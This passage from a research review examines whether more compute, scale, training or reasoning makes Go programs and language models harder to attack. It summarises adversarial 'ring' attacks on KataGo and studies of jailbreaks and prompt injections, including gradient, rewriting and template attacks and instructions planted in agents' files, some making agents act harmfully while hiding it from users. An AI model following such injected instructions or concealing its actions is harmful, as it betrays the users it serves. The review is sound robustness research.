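where the adversary may not use more compute per move than π does. At p = 50%, this can't exceed the compute that went into π itself, because a second program of the same kind would win half the games. It is therefore natural to express the cost as a fraction of the victim's training. The cyclic adversary used about 14% for a win rate far above 50%. If the attacker can copy the victim's weights, the cost at the 50% level is zero, so the measure is only informative when the weights are secret or the required win rate is higher.

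Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim uses more compute per move. For comparison, the victim also plays against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim isn't correcting its mistakes as efficiently as its general strength would suggest. A victim's overall score is its slowest rate of improvement against any adversary the attacker could plausibly train.

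Proving a system safe is still hard when researchers measure how much effort an attack takes. As with exploitability, they can only test the attack methods they know, so their estimate can fall suddenly when someone invents a better one.

An attack that takes a lot of compute to find can also be easy to use. The cyclic attack took thousands of GPU-days to discover, but Kellin Pelrine learned it from game records and carried it out by hand. Once an attack is published, the compute needed to find it offers little protection unless the defender can repair the system and force the attacker to train again.

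Finally, the middle view, that attacks only become more expensive, depends on whether the attacker's compute is measured alone or relative to the defender's. An attack on a stronger program may take more GPU-days but a smaller fraction of the compute used to train that program.

### Where the views predict different results

The clearest disagreement is about what happens to attack success as the victim searches more. Strong optimists think it reaches zero at a practical number of visits and stays there when the attacker trains a new adversary. Sceptics expect retraining to restore much of the lost success. Those in between also expect retraining to work, but to take increasing resources.

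Sceptics also expect a better network to keep this blind spot or develop others, because training still rewards good results on average. Testing this requires training adversaries against the better network.

It is uncertain whether language models behave like KataGo. Optimists can't rely on the convergence proof for tree search when discussing language models. But much of the sceptical argument concerns self-play and the PUCT rule, so it may not apply to models that learn largely from human text and reason in words.

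The offence-defence balance describes whether attack success rises or falls when both sides use more compute. A Go program that searches twice as much needs more compute for every move it plays, but an attacker who trains against the searching program also needs more compute for each training game. The extra search helps the defender only if the added burden on the attacker outweighs the defender's own extra compute.

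## Whether larger, later or differently built Go networks lose the weakness

Searching longer may compensate for a network's errors, but a better network might not make them. A network could be better because it has trained for longer, is larger, or processes the board differently. Researchers have tested longer training and different designs fairly directly, but there seems to be no clean test of size.

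### Longer training

Wang and colleagues first trained their cyclic adversary against cp39, an early checkpoint (a saved version of the network), and worked up to Latest, their name for the strongest network of 2022. They saved versions of the adversary along the way and tested them against cp39, Latest and cp127, a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. All three networks played without search.

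The versions of the adversary that beat Latest also did well against cp127 but not against cp39. If training only removed errors, cp39 would have every error that Latest has, and attacks on Latest should usually work on it too. An early version of the adversary that beat cp39 did poorly against both later networks. So training had removed the weakness that the adversary exploited first, as optimists would expect, but another seems to have appeared in its place. Wang and colleagues suggest that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities.

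Cp39 is a much weaker player, so it may simply place its stones so differently that the ring never forms, even if it would misjudge one that did. Match results alone can't rule this out, but showing cp39 a set of finished rings and checking its evaluations would help.

The good transfer between cp127 and Latest is more informative. If the same attack beats both, then roughly the last three quarters of KataGo's training up to 2022, on the order of 12,000 GPU-days, did not remove the weakness, as sceptics would expect. But the comparison doesn't show whether finding an attack took more compute as KataGo improved. Testing that would require training a fresh adversary against each checkpoint with the same amount of compute, whereas Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against a sequence of opponents.

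Comparing Latest with checkpoints from after 2022 wouldn't isolate the effect of longer training, because since December 2022 a small share of KataGo's training games have started from ring positions.

### Larger networks

A KataGo network is a stack of blocks, each a small group of layers, and it keeps a set of numbers, called channels, for every point on the board. In the standard design, a block has two layers that each look at 3×3 areas of the board. The number of weights is therefore about

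2 × 9 × blocks × channels²

The strongest network of 2022 had 40 blocks of 256 channels, or about 47 million weights. A later victim had 60 blocks of 320 channels, or about 111 million weights. The adversaries had only six blocks of 96 channels, or about one million weights.

Researchers have trained adversaries against victims of several sizes:

| Victim | Blocks × channels | Trained on ring positions | Win rate of an adversary trained against it (victim at 4,096 visits) |
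|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 40 × 256 | No | 97% |
| May 2023 network | 60 × 320 | Yes | 47% |
| December 2023 network | 18 × 384, newer block design | Yes, over twice as much | 65% |

The adversary succeeds about half as often in the second row as in the first. The 60-block network is 2.3 times larger, but it had also trained on rings, and this training probably explains much of the difference. The original adversary, which had not trained against this network, won none of 50 games when the network used just 32 visits. It needed another 1,155 GPU-days of training to reach 47%.

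The third row doesn't settle the matter either. According to KataGo's *Releases* page, networks of the newer 18-block design are about as strong as the 60-block ones and run faster, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of strength. The adversary did better against the 18-block network even though that network had been trained on more rings. This might be due to the network's design, the adversary's head start, or both. Tseng and colleagues started with the adversary that had already learned to beat the 60-block network and trained it further.

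A clean test would train networks of several sizes with the same design and the same amount of self-play, leave ring positions out of their training, and then train a separate adversary against each with a fixed budget. It would also need to hold either visits or computing time equal, because a larger network takes longer over each visit and so gets more compute per move when visits are equal. So far, the only comparison of sizes within one design covers a factor of 2.3. Tseng and colleagues did not test KataGo's larger 28-block networks, and nobody seems to have published an attack on those since.

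Some indirect evidence also suggests that lack of capacity is not why networks misjudge rings. The adversary's network has only about a million weights, yet it learned enough about rings to build them, hide the danger and capture them, though with help from its own search and from access to the victim's network. The main difference is that the adversary encountered rings in game after game, while the victim almost never did.

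This argues against the simplest form of the optimists' claim, that a network only needs to be larger to learn the right concept. But a larger network might still generalise better from the same examples, since networks trained on some kinds of ring went on to lose to others. Testing this would require varying network size while keeping the ring training fixed.

### The same weakness in other Go programs

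If neither more training nor a moderately larger network removed the weakness, the network's design might be at fault. Go programs from other teams have the weakness too, which is one reason to suspect the design.

Wang and colleagues played their cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it still modelled both opponents as KataGo. These rates are low, but a player of novice strength should win practically no games against such programs by ordinary play.

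People adapt to a new opponent much better than this adversary does. Besides Kellin Pelrine's win against Leela Zero, other players have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo therefore measures how well it plays against an unfamiliar program, not how robust ELF OpenGo is.

A Go program that resists cyclic attacks may still be vulnerable to other kinds. Wang and colleagues describe an independent attack on a proprietary copy of AlphaZero that won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% at 800 visits. In an online discussion, a member of Wang's team said that an example board from that work looked quite different from a cyclic attack.

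### The convolution hypothesis

Tseng and colleagues reasoned that the cyclic weakness might have a different cause in each program, but that a shared feature was more likely to be responsible. One candidate was the convolutional network, which all the open-source programs use and the closed-source ones probably use.

A convolutional layer computes new values for each point on the board from the old values of that point and its neighbours, using the same rule everywhere. Information therefore travels one step per layer, and the network learns to judge a large group by combining many local calculations. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on some larger groups. For example, it might fail on a ring because the network counts the same liberties repeatedly, as he also suggested.

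Distance alone is probably not the obstacle. In a network of forty blocks with two layers each, information can travel 80 steps, far more than it takes to cross a 19×19 board. KataGo also uses global pooling, which gives every point a summary of the whole board. But that summary doesn't identify which stones belong to the same group, so the network may still rely on a local rule for that.

To look for the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared its activity with and without a ring, again changing a single stone to break the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels at layer 26. A later network that had trained on ring positions differed from the 2022 network in those channels in much the same way. This is good evidence of where the network handles rings, and it would be consistent with a calculation that needs many layers to travel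 along a group. But it doesn't show why the network gets the answer wrong.

An easy way to test the hypothesis is to let each layer take input from a larger neighbourhood. The team member who discussed the AlphaZero attack online also reported trying this and seeing no improvement. However, those networks had learned from KataGo's old self-play games, so they may have picked up the blind spot from that data.

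### A transformer trained from scratch

Tseng and colleagues then ran a better test, replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer while keeping the general training recipe. Transformers use attention, a mechanism that lets the network relate each part of the board directly to every other part within a single layer. If KataGo misjudges rings because information has to pass from stone to stone, a transformer should do much better.

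The network had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days. Because it learned only from games it played against itself, it could not have inherited errors from humans or convolutional programs, whose games were used to train earlier Go transformers.

Tseng and colleagues put the vision transformer at about the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 visits per move, whereas KataGo reaches that level at around 64. The project's web page *Vision transformer* gives an estimated Elo rating of 3,877 and describes three games against professionals, played at 65,536 visits. The program beat Yilun Yang by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li after going wrong in the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening. Li then agreed to avoid the opening, and the program won the rematch by four points.

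Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After more training against the transformer, it won 78%, even though the transformer now used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting. He built a loose square of stones in the first 56 moves, then slowly closed in on the ring that formed around it. He kept plenty of liberties for his own surrounding groups, so the transformer would have had to notice the danger early to save itself.

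The retrained adversary's games look a little different from the earlier ones, with smaller groups inside the ring and very crowded boards. In one game the transformer captured the group inside, which would normally save the ring, but the adversary moved back into the space, built a second group there and captured the ring 80 moves later.

These results refute the claim that only convolutional networks misjudge rings. Long distances don't seem to be necessary for the mistake, since the transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. The experiment did not compare a transformer with a convolutional network of equal strength, so convolution could still make the problem worse. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. Theirs had less than 4% of the training time of the 2022 KataGo network.

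Having ruled out convolution as the common cause, the researchers mainly suspect self-play. The transformer's loss to Li gives this some support. The flying dagger opening was a known weakness of earlier Go programs, and KataGo's developers dealt with it by adding hand-made positions to the training. The transformer had no such positions and misplayed the same opening. Self-play apparently left the same weakness in two very different kinds of network, in an opening that professionals play.

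### A network that mixes both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) reports a more hopeful result from combining convolution with attention. Its network, ResTNet, has ten blocks, of which the fourth, seventh and tenth are transformer blocks. The researchers compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of through self-play.

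The convolutional network and ResTNet each played 30 games against the cyclic adversary from each of 24 openings, or 720 games per network. The openings came from games between the adversary and KataGo, and each had a ring already on the board. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of its games and ResTNet in 23.91%. ResTNet did better from every opening, but its results varied widely. It lost no games from one opening and half from another.

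Ju and colleagues also tested the networks' predictions of who would own the ring at the end of the game. Predictions ranged from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favors neither player, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's error averaged 2.58 and was above 3.5, close to the maximum, in 11 of the 24 games. ResTNet's error averaged 1.07, which is much lower but still no better than predicting 0 in every game.

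To save a ring, a program has to detect the danger early enough to respond, so judging the ring correctly at the end of the game is also not enough. In three of the games, the convolutional network's error was below 0.004, but the adversary won 67%, 80% and 93% of the games that started from those openings.

The improvement probably didn't come from greater size. In the six-block versions that Ju and colleagues trained on a 9×9 board, the best mixed network had 6.0 million parameters and the convolutional one had 7.1 million. The mixed network was slower but won more games. A network with only transformer blocks did worst of the three, which may help explain why Tseng and colleagues' transformer needed so many visits to play well. Attention seems useful for patterns that stretch across the board, but the network still needs convolution for local fighting.

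The fall from 70% to 24% with ResTNet is good evidence that attention helps a network deal with a known kind of ring, but hardly any evidence about what an attacker could achieve by looking for a new one. Ju and colleagues used the original adversary and did not retrain it against ResTNet. Retraining could raise the 24% figure considerably, since the vision transformer's losses rose from 2.5% to 78% once the adversary had trained against it.

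The experiment also suggests that self-play is not the only kind of training that leaves the blind spot, since the convolutional network had never played against itself and still misjudged rings badly. This is limited evidence, because the network was small and may have had many other faults. Strong human players rarely build large rings either, so large rings are rare in both kinds of training data. Tseng and colleagues allowed for a broader cause when they wrote that it could be AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally.

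If the underlying problem is a shortage of examples, a new design would help only as far as it lets a network learn more from the few it gets. ResTNet may do that, and Ju and colleagues believe that training it by self-play would lower the adversary's success further. Someone would need to train it this way and then retrain the adversary against it before drawing any conclusion about robustness.

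### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has released a major new network design based on transformers, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. By August 2026 the service had switched to the strongest network of this design. It reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed and with the same number of visits, and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. AI Sensei has an interest in presenting the change favourably, and misreadings in customers' games are average-case errors, so a drop in them does not show that the new networks resist adversaries better.

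These networks would be a much better test than the 2024 transformer. That transformer was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation, which could explain why it was vulnerable. The same explanation wouldn't apply to a transformer that is stronger than KataGo's older networks. No one seems to have published an attack on the new networks, but every published attempt to train an adversary against a KataGo network has found a way to win a large share of games, at least at moderate visit counts, so it would be surprising if one failed here.

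A match in Seoul in July 2026 gives some evidence of how far KataGo is above humans today. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts this handicap at 18.5 points, and some analysts had thought before the match that he might need as many as six stones. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls two stones only a slight advantage, roughly like having one extra move at the start.

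Shin resigned the first game when he was almost 29 points behind, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The conditions limited KataGo's search. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that the program had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours, plus 30 seconds per move after that. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says that KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If a variation means roughly one visit, 26,000 is well above the threshold for superhuman play and within the range researchers have used in their attacks.

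Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But the result doesn't make KataGo any less superhuman. Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

Accounts of the match also describe Shin playing conventional Go very well. In the second game, he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo with conventional play. Pelrine had given an older, customised version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won, because he knew how to build a ring.

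## Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Nobody has tested the effect of network size in isolation in Go, but this is easier with language models. Developers often release the same design in several sizes with the same training data, so a researcher can attack each size in the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, where the largest model was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Some of these researchers had previously attacked KataGo.

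Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

Before 2025 the evidence on size was limited and mixed. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had people try to get harmful output from models of three sizes. Howe and colleagues describe the result as a weak correlation between size and resistance, with too few sizes to show a clear trend. They also cite attacks that fill a model's input with many examples of bad behaviour. These attacks often work better on larger models, which can take in longer inputs.

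### How the experiment worked

Howe and colleagues used two families of models. Pythia is an open series with a consistent design, and every size was trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens. Its general performance is weak, but it covers an unusually wide range of sizes, and the models used here ran from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, a stronger family, on 18 trillion tokens that it has not released. The Qwen models used had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

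The researchers turned most of these models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks: spotting spam, telling whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. For a seventh task, they tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained for safety, refused harmful requests.

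Classifiers have two advantages here. Their answers are either right or wrong, whereas deciding whether a chat model has really helped with a harmful request takes judgement (the researchers used GPT-4o for this). Very small models can also do the tasks, so models can be compared meaningfully across a wide range of sizes. The smallest Pythia model sorted at least 98% of emails correctly and the largest at least 99%. On the refusal task, however, the smallest Qwen model refused only about 56% of harmful requests even without an attack, compared with 98% for the largest.

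The attack success rate in this experiment is

(examples the model got right before the attack and wrong after it) / (examples it got right before the attack)

Leaving out the examples that the model already got wrong keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks. On the helpfulness task, Pythia models were right only about 61% of the time in the worst cases, so if every error counted, an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed about 39% of the time. Larger models would also look more robust on tasks where they were only more accurate. But the rule also means that a weak model is tested only on the examples it finds easiest. This matters most for the refusal task, where the smallest model often fails even without an attack.

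All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. One tries random strings until something works or its budget runs out. Another improves the string step by step using the model's gradients, which requires access to the weights. The third builds the string gradually from promising candidates and doesn't need gradients. The researchers ran the gradient attack separately on each example, which makes it very strong. They also set its strength differently for each task, to keep the success rate away from 0% and 100%. Success rates can therefore be compared across model sizes within a task, but not between tasks.

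### Size without safety training

Attacks succeeded less often against larger models on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, even though nobody had trained these models to resist attacks.

Larger models were not visibly harder to attack on the word-length task, although they were better at the task itself. Accuracy without an attack rose from at least 88% for the smallest model to at least 96% for the largest. This fits sceptics' expectation that average performance can improve without resistance to attack improving.

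On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse under attack than one with 124 million. The results are noisy even as medians over at least three training runs, so this may not mean that size makes models easier to attack, but it does make a reliable benefit from size unlikely.

In the Qwen family, larger models seemed harder to attack on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not obviously on helpfulness. Robustness also varied less with size than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues think this is partly because the Qwen models cover a narrower range of sizes. They suspect the training data, much of which came from larger models, also contributed. Results for the other two attacks were similarly mixed.

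The exception was the refusal task, where each larger Qwen model resisted attacks better than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' safety training, because larger models seem to learn more from the same amount of it. On this explanation, size improves robustness only by making safety training more effective. This is plausible, and their experiments with adversarial training support it, but they did not vary Qwen's safety training to check.

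### Size combined with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model on new examples and added 200 of the attacked texts to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from this pool and some unmodified. New attacks matter because a model trained only on old ones may learn to resist only those.

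On several tasks, five rounds of the training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute. The compute required to train on one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger saves compute only if it needs less than a tenth as many examples. The larger models' advantage was smaller than that. Needing fewer examples is valuable when skilled people have to write the attacks by hand, but when a program can generate attacks endlessly, compute is the limit and a smaller model needs less of it to become equally robust.

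Models that started with an advantage because of their size kept it during adversarial training but did not increase it. All the models remained vulnerable to an attacker who used enough additional compute.

It also matters whether the training helps against attacks the model has not seen. Howe and colleagues tried several changes:

- **A weaker attack.** Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against the attack that builds its string from candidates. Larger models had no special advantage.
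- **A stronger attack.** After training only on random strings, small models improved somewhat against the gradient attack, whose success fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less. The researchers suspect that simple tricks are enough to bring a very high rate down a little, and that larger models, which start lower, need something more sophisticated.
- **A string in a slightly different place.** In training, the string came at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted it nine-tenths of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
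- **A string at the beginning.** No model of any size reliably carried its robustness over to this case. The test was expensive, so the researchers ran it with only one random seed.

These last two results partly support the optimists' hope that a larger network will learn a general concept where a small one learns a shortcut. The large models had learned something broader than "ignore odd strings at the very end", but not as broad as "ignore odd strings wherever they are". Go networks showed a similar limit when they trained on some kinds of ring and then lost to others.

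### Which attacks size protects against

Howe and colleagues used attacks that insert apparent gibberish. Many real jailbreaks use ordinary language, and model size may affect these differently. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of attack. They argue that the attack success rate alone is misleading because some attempts take far more compute than others, so they also measured how much compute an attacker uses.

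The comparison of sizes used 200 harmful requests and the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A gradient attack optimised a string of tokens as before. In a rewriting attack, a second language model kept revising the request in response to the victim's answers. A template attack inserted the request into one of eight ready-made prompts designed to disguise it. Each attack could take up to ten steps, and another language model judged whether it had worked.

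| Model size | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The first number in each cell is the average compute spent per request, in trillions of operations, by the time the attack had succeeded on half of the requests. The percentage is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

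The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of compute, but little against those that don't.

However, the gap is partly a result of how compute is counted. Each step of the gradient attack runs the victim about 130 times, so a step takes up to fifteen times as much compute against the 7-billion model because that model is about fifteen times larger. Much of the 20-fold increase would appear even if the attack needed the same number of steps against both models. A template step needs only one answer from the victim and one verdict from the judge, and the judge uses about the same compute whichever model is under attack. The success rates within ten steps are a better guide to whether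 the model itself became harder to attack. They fall by 26 percentage points for the gradient attack and five for the templates, which supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically.

An attacker may also be able to avoid the extra effort of attacking a large model by preparing the attack on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used them on a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The strings succeeded on 15% of the requests, and further optimisation didn't raise this much. So the shortcut works, but probably far less well than attacking the larger model directly.

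Training made a bigger difference than size. The same team tested Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training, all with the same number of parameters. The template attack succeeded on every request against the version with no training as an assistant. The success rate fell to 50% after the model learned to imitate good answers, then rose to 67% after training on people's preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The last two stages, which are meant to make the model more useful, also made it easier to jailbreak.

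Even training aimed at safety had mixed effects. The rewriting attack succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but 75% of the time against a version with additional safety training. The gradient attack's success rate, however, rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which used natural-language attacks rather than strings of odd tokens.

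These models are small, and none of the attacks was tailored to a particular model's defences. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a leading model today, but they are evidence against the idea that robustness is a single quantity that rises with scale.

### Capability and robustness among leading models

Developers seldom reveal how many parameters their leading models have, so comparisons of these models use test scores or release dates instead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The models worked as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without showing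 any sign of it in its reply to the user. The research team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust. The correlation between test score and attack success rate was −0.31, but one that size could easily arise by chance among 13 models (p = 0.3). Even if it were real, it would account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%.

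Within one model family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models. The success rates were 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Models from one developer and generation probably share much of their safety training, so this comparison may come closer to isolating the effect of capability, but it covers only three models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

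In an academic test, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in the files and program output that agents came across during 40 tasks in a computer terminal. It tested 19 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and again correlated weakly (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

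In agent tests, a weak model may seem robust because it gives up early or fails at the attacker's task as well, since an agent must find a planted instruction and be competent enough to follow it. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only examples the model got right. Consistent with this problem, Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took longer over tasks when not under attack. Real robustness could therefore be improving with capability somewhat faster than the weak correlations suggest.

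### From one generation to the next

Anthropic publishes the most detailed comparisons between generations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports how often prompt injections succeeded when the models ran without additional safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
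| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

These figures are shares of all attempts, and the models reasoned before acting. Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in all three settings. Opus 4.8 had itself improved on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which VentureBeat gives a web-browsing rate of 50.7%.

But the differences don't follow capability. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable, yet Sonnet 5 had by far the lowest rate in web browsing. Mythos 5's rate there was about 30 times as high and almost matched that of Opus 4.8, though it did well in the other two settings. The earlier Mythos Preview had a rate of only 5.9%, according to VentureBeat. The two Mythos figures come from different system cards, but both cards give 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so the test was probably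 the same. If so, Mythos 5 was about five times as easy to attack as Mythos Preview.

Other developers' models have not become steadily more robust either. Anthropic also ran 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan contest and estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts. The rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, it barely changed between GPT-5.5 (20.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%), the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions. The other two, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%, so the most capable member of the family was the most robust, as with the Claude 4.5 models. Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, although the attacks came from an outside contest. It tested its own models without safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, which if anything would favour its competitors.

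How much Opus 5 improved also depends on whether the attacker gets one try or many. In the coding test, each attempt succeeded less than a twelfth as often as it did against Opus 4.8. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked fell by less than half, from 23 for Opus 4.8 to 13 for Opus 5.

Earlier results show the same effect. In the Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one very strong attack had a 4.7% chance of breaking through Opus 4.5's defences, ten had a 33.6% chance and a hundred had a 63% chance. The same model's rate in the public contest was only 0.5%. The success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through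 the screen, without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200.

The coding results may also overstate the robustness of the newest models, because Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that had learned from attacking earlier models. Language models may not behave like Go programs, where retraining the adversary made a large difference, but a low success rate for an attacker prepared for other models is still weak evidence of robustness. The computer-use test provides better evidence, though from a small set of scenarios, because the attacker could optimise directly against the test cases. Attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded only 0.54% of the time, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

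### Why these comparisons cannot isolate capability

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in its safety training as well as its capability. Prompt injection is one of Anthropic's stated priorities, so Opus 5's better results may come more from that work than from general ability. Developers may also use the tests to improve new models. After the first contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models for this purpose. The contest has continued, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its organisers planned to use new scenarios and current models in each round, which keeps the test up to date but makes success rates hard to compare across rounds.

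If general capability were responsible, other kinds of resistance should improve too. When Anthropic gave its models openly malicious coding requests, Opus 4.8 refused 89.4% and Opus 5 refused 89.0%. With malicious requests to operate a computer, refusals rose from 81.7% to 93.8%. These requests weren't disguised, so they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but the uneven change looks more like the effect of specific training than a general rise in ability.

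Filters around the model also make it harder to compare models. Anthropic's strongest safeguards for browsing combine a detector that looks for planted instructions in what the model reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both switched on, the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 fell from 29.7% to zero in 129 scenarios. The rate was also zero for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so testing only the finished product would show no difference between these models. Simpler measures can also have a large effect. On a set of cases where attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% just by adding defensive instructions to the prompt, although some models then did worse at their ordinary tasks.

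The zero in Anthropic's browser test also comes from only ten attempts per scenario. In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

To isolate the effect of capability, a developer would have to give several sizes of a current model the same safety training, switch off the filters and prepare a new attack against each size. The adversarial training experiments by Howe and colleagues come closest, but they used classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

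## Whether more reasoning time protects language models

Reasoning effort is easier to isolate than model size because a tester can make the same model reason for longer without changing its weights or safety training. Reasoning tokens are therefore a language model's closest equivalent to KataGo's search visits, which a user can also increase without changing the network. Researchers have varied the amount of reasoning under many kinds of attack, and the effects of adding more range from stopping almost all attacks to making them succeed more often.

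### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They had not trained either model against attacks on the tasks they used. They varied the model's reasoning effort and the attacker's effort, and measured how often the attack succeeded at each combination.

The simplest tasks were addition, multiplication and a standard set of mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything inside a marked block, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Whether an attack had worked was indisputable, because each problem has one right answer and the rule about the block is unambiguous.

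One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack more effective, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. There was an exception when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer. This attack failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because the model couldn't work out what the attacker was asking for. With more reasoning, the success rate rose and then fell.

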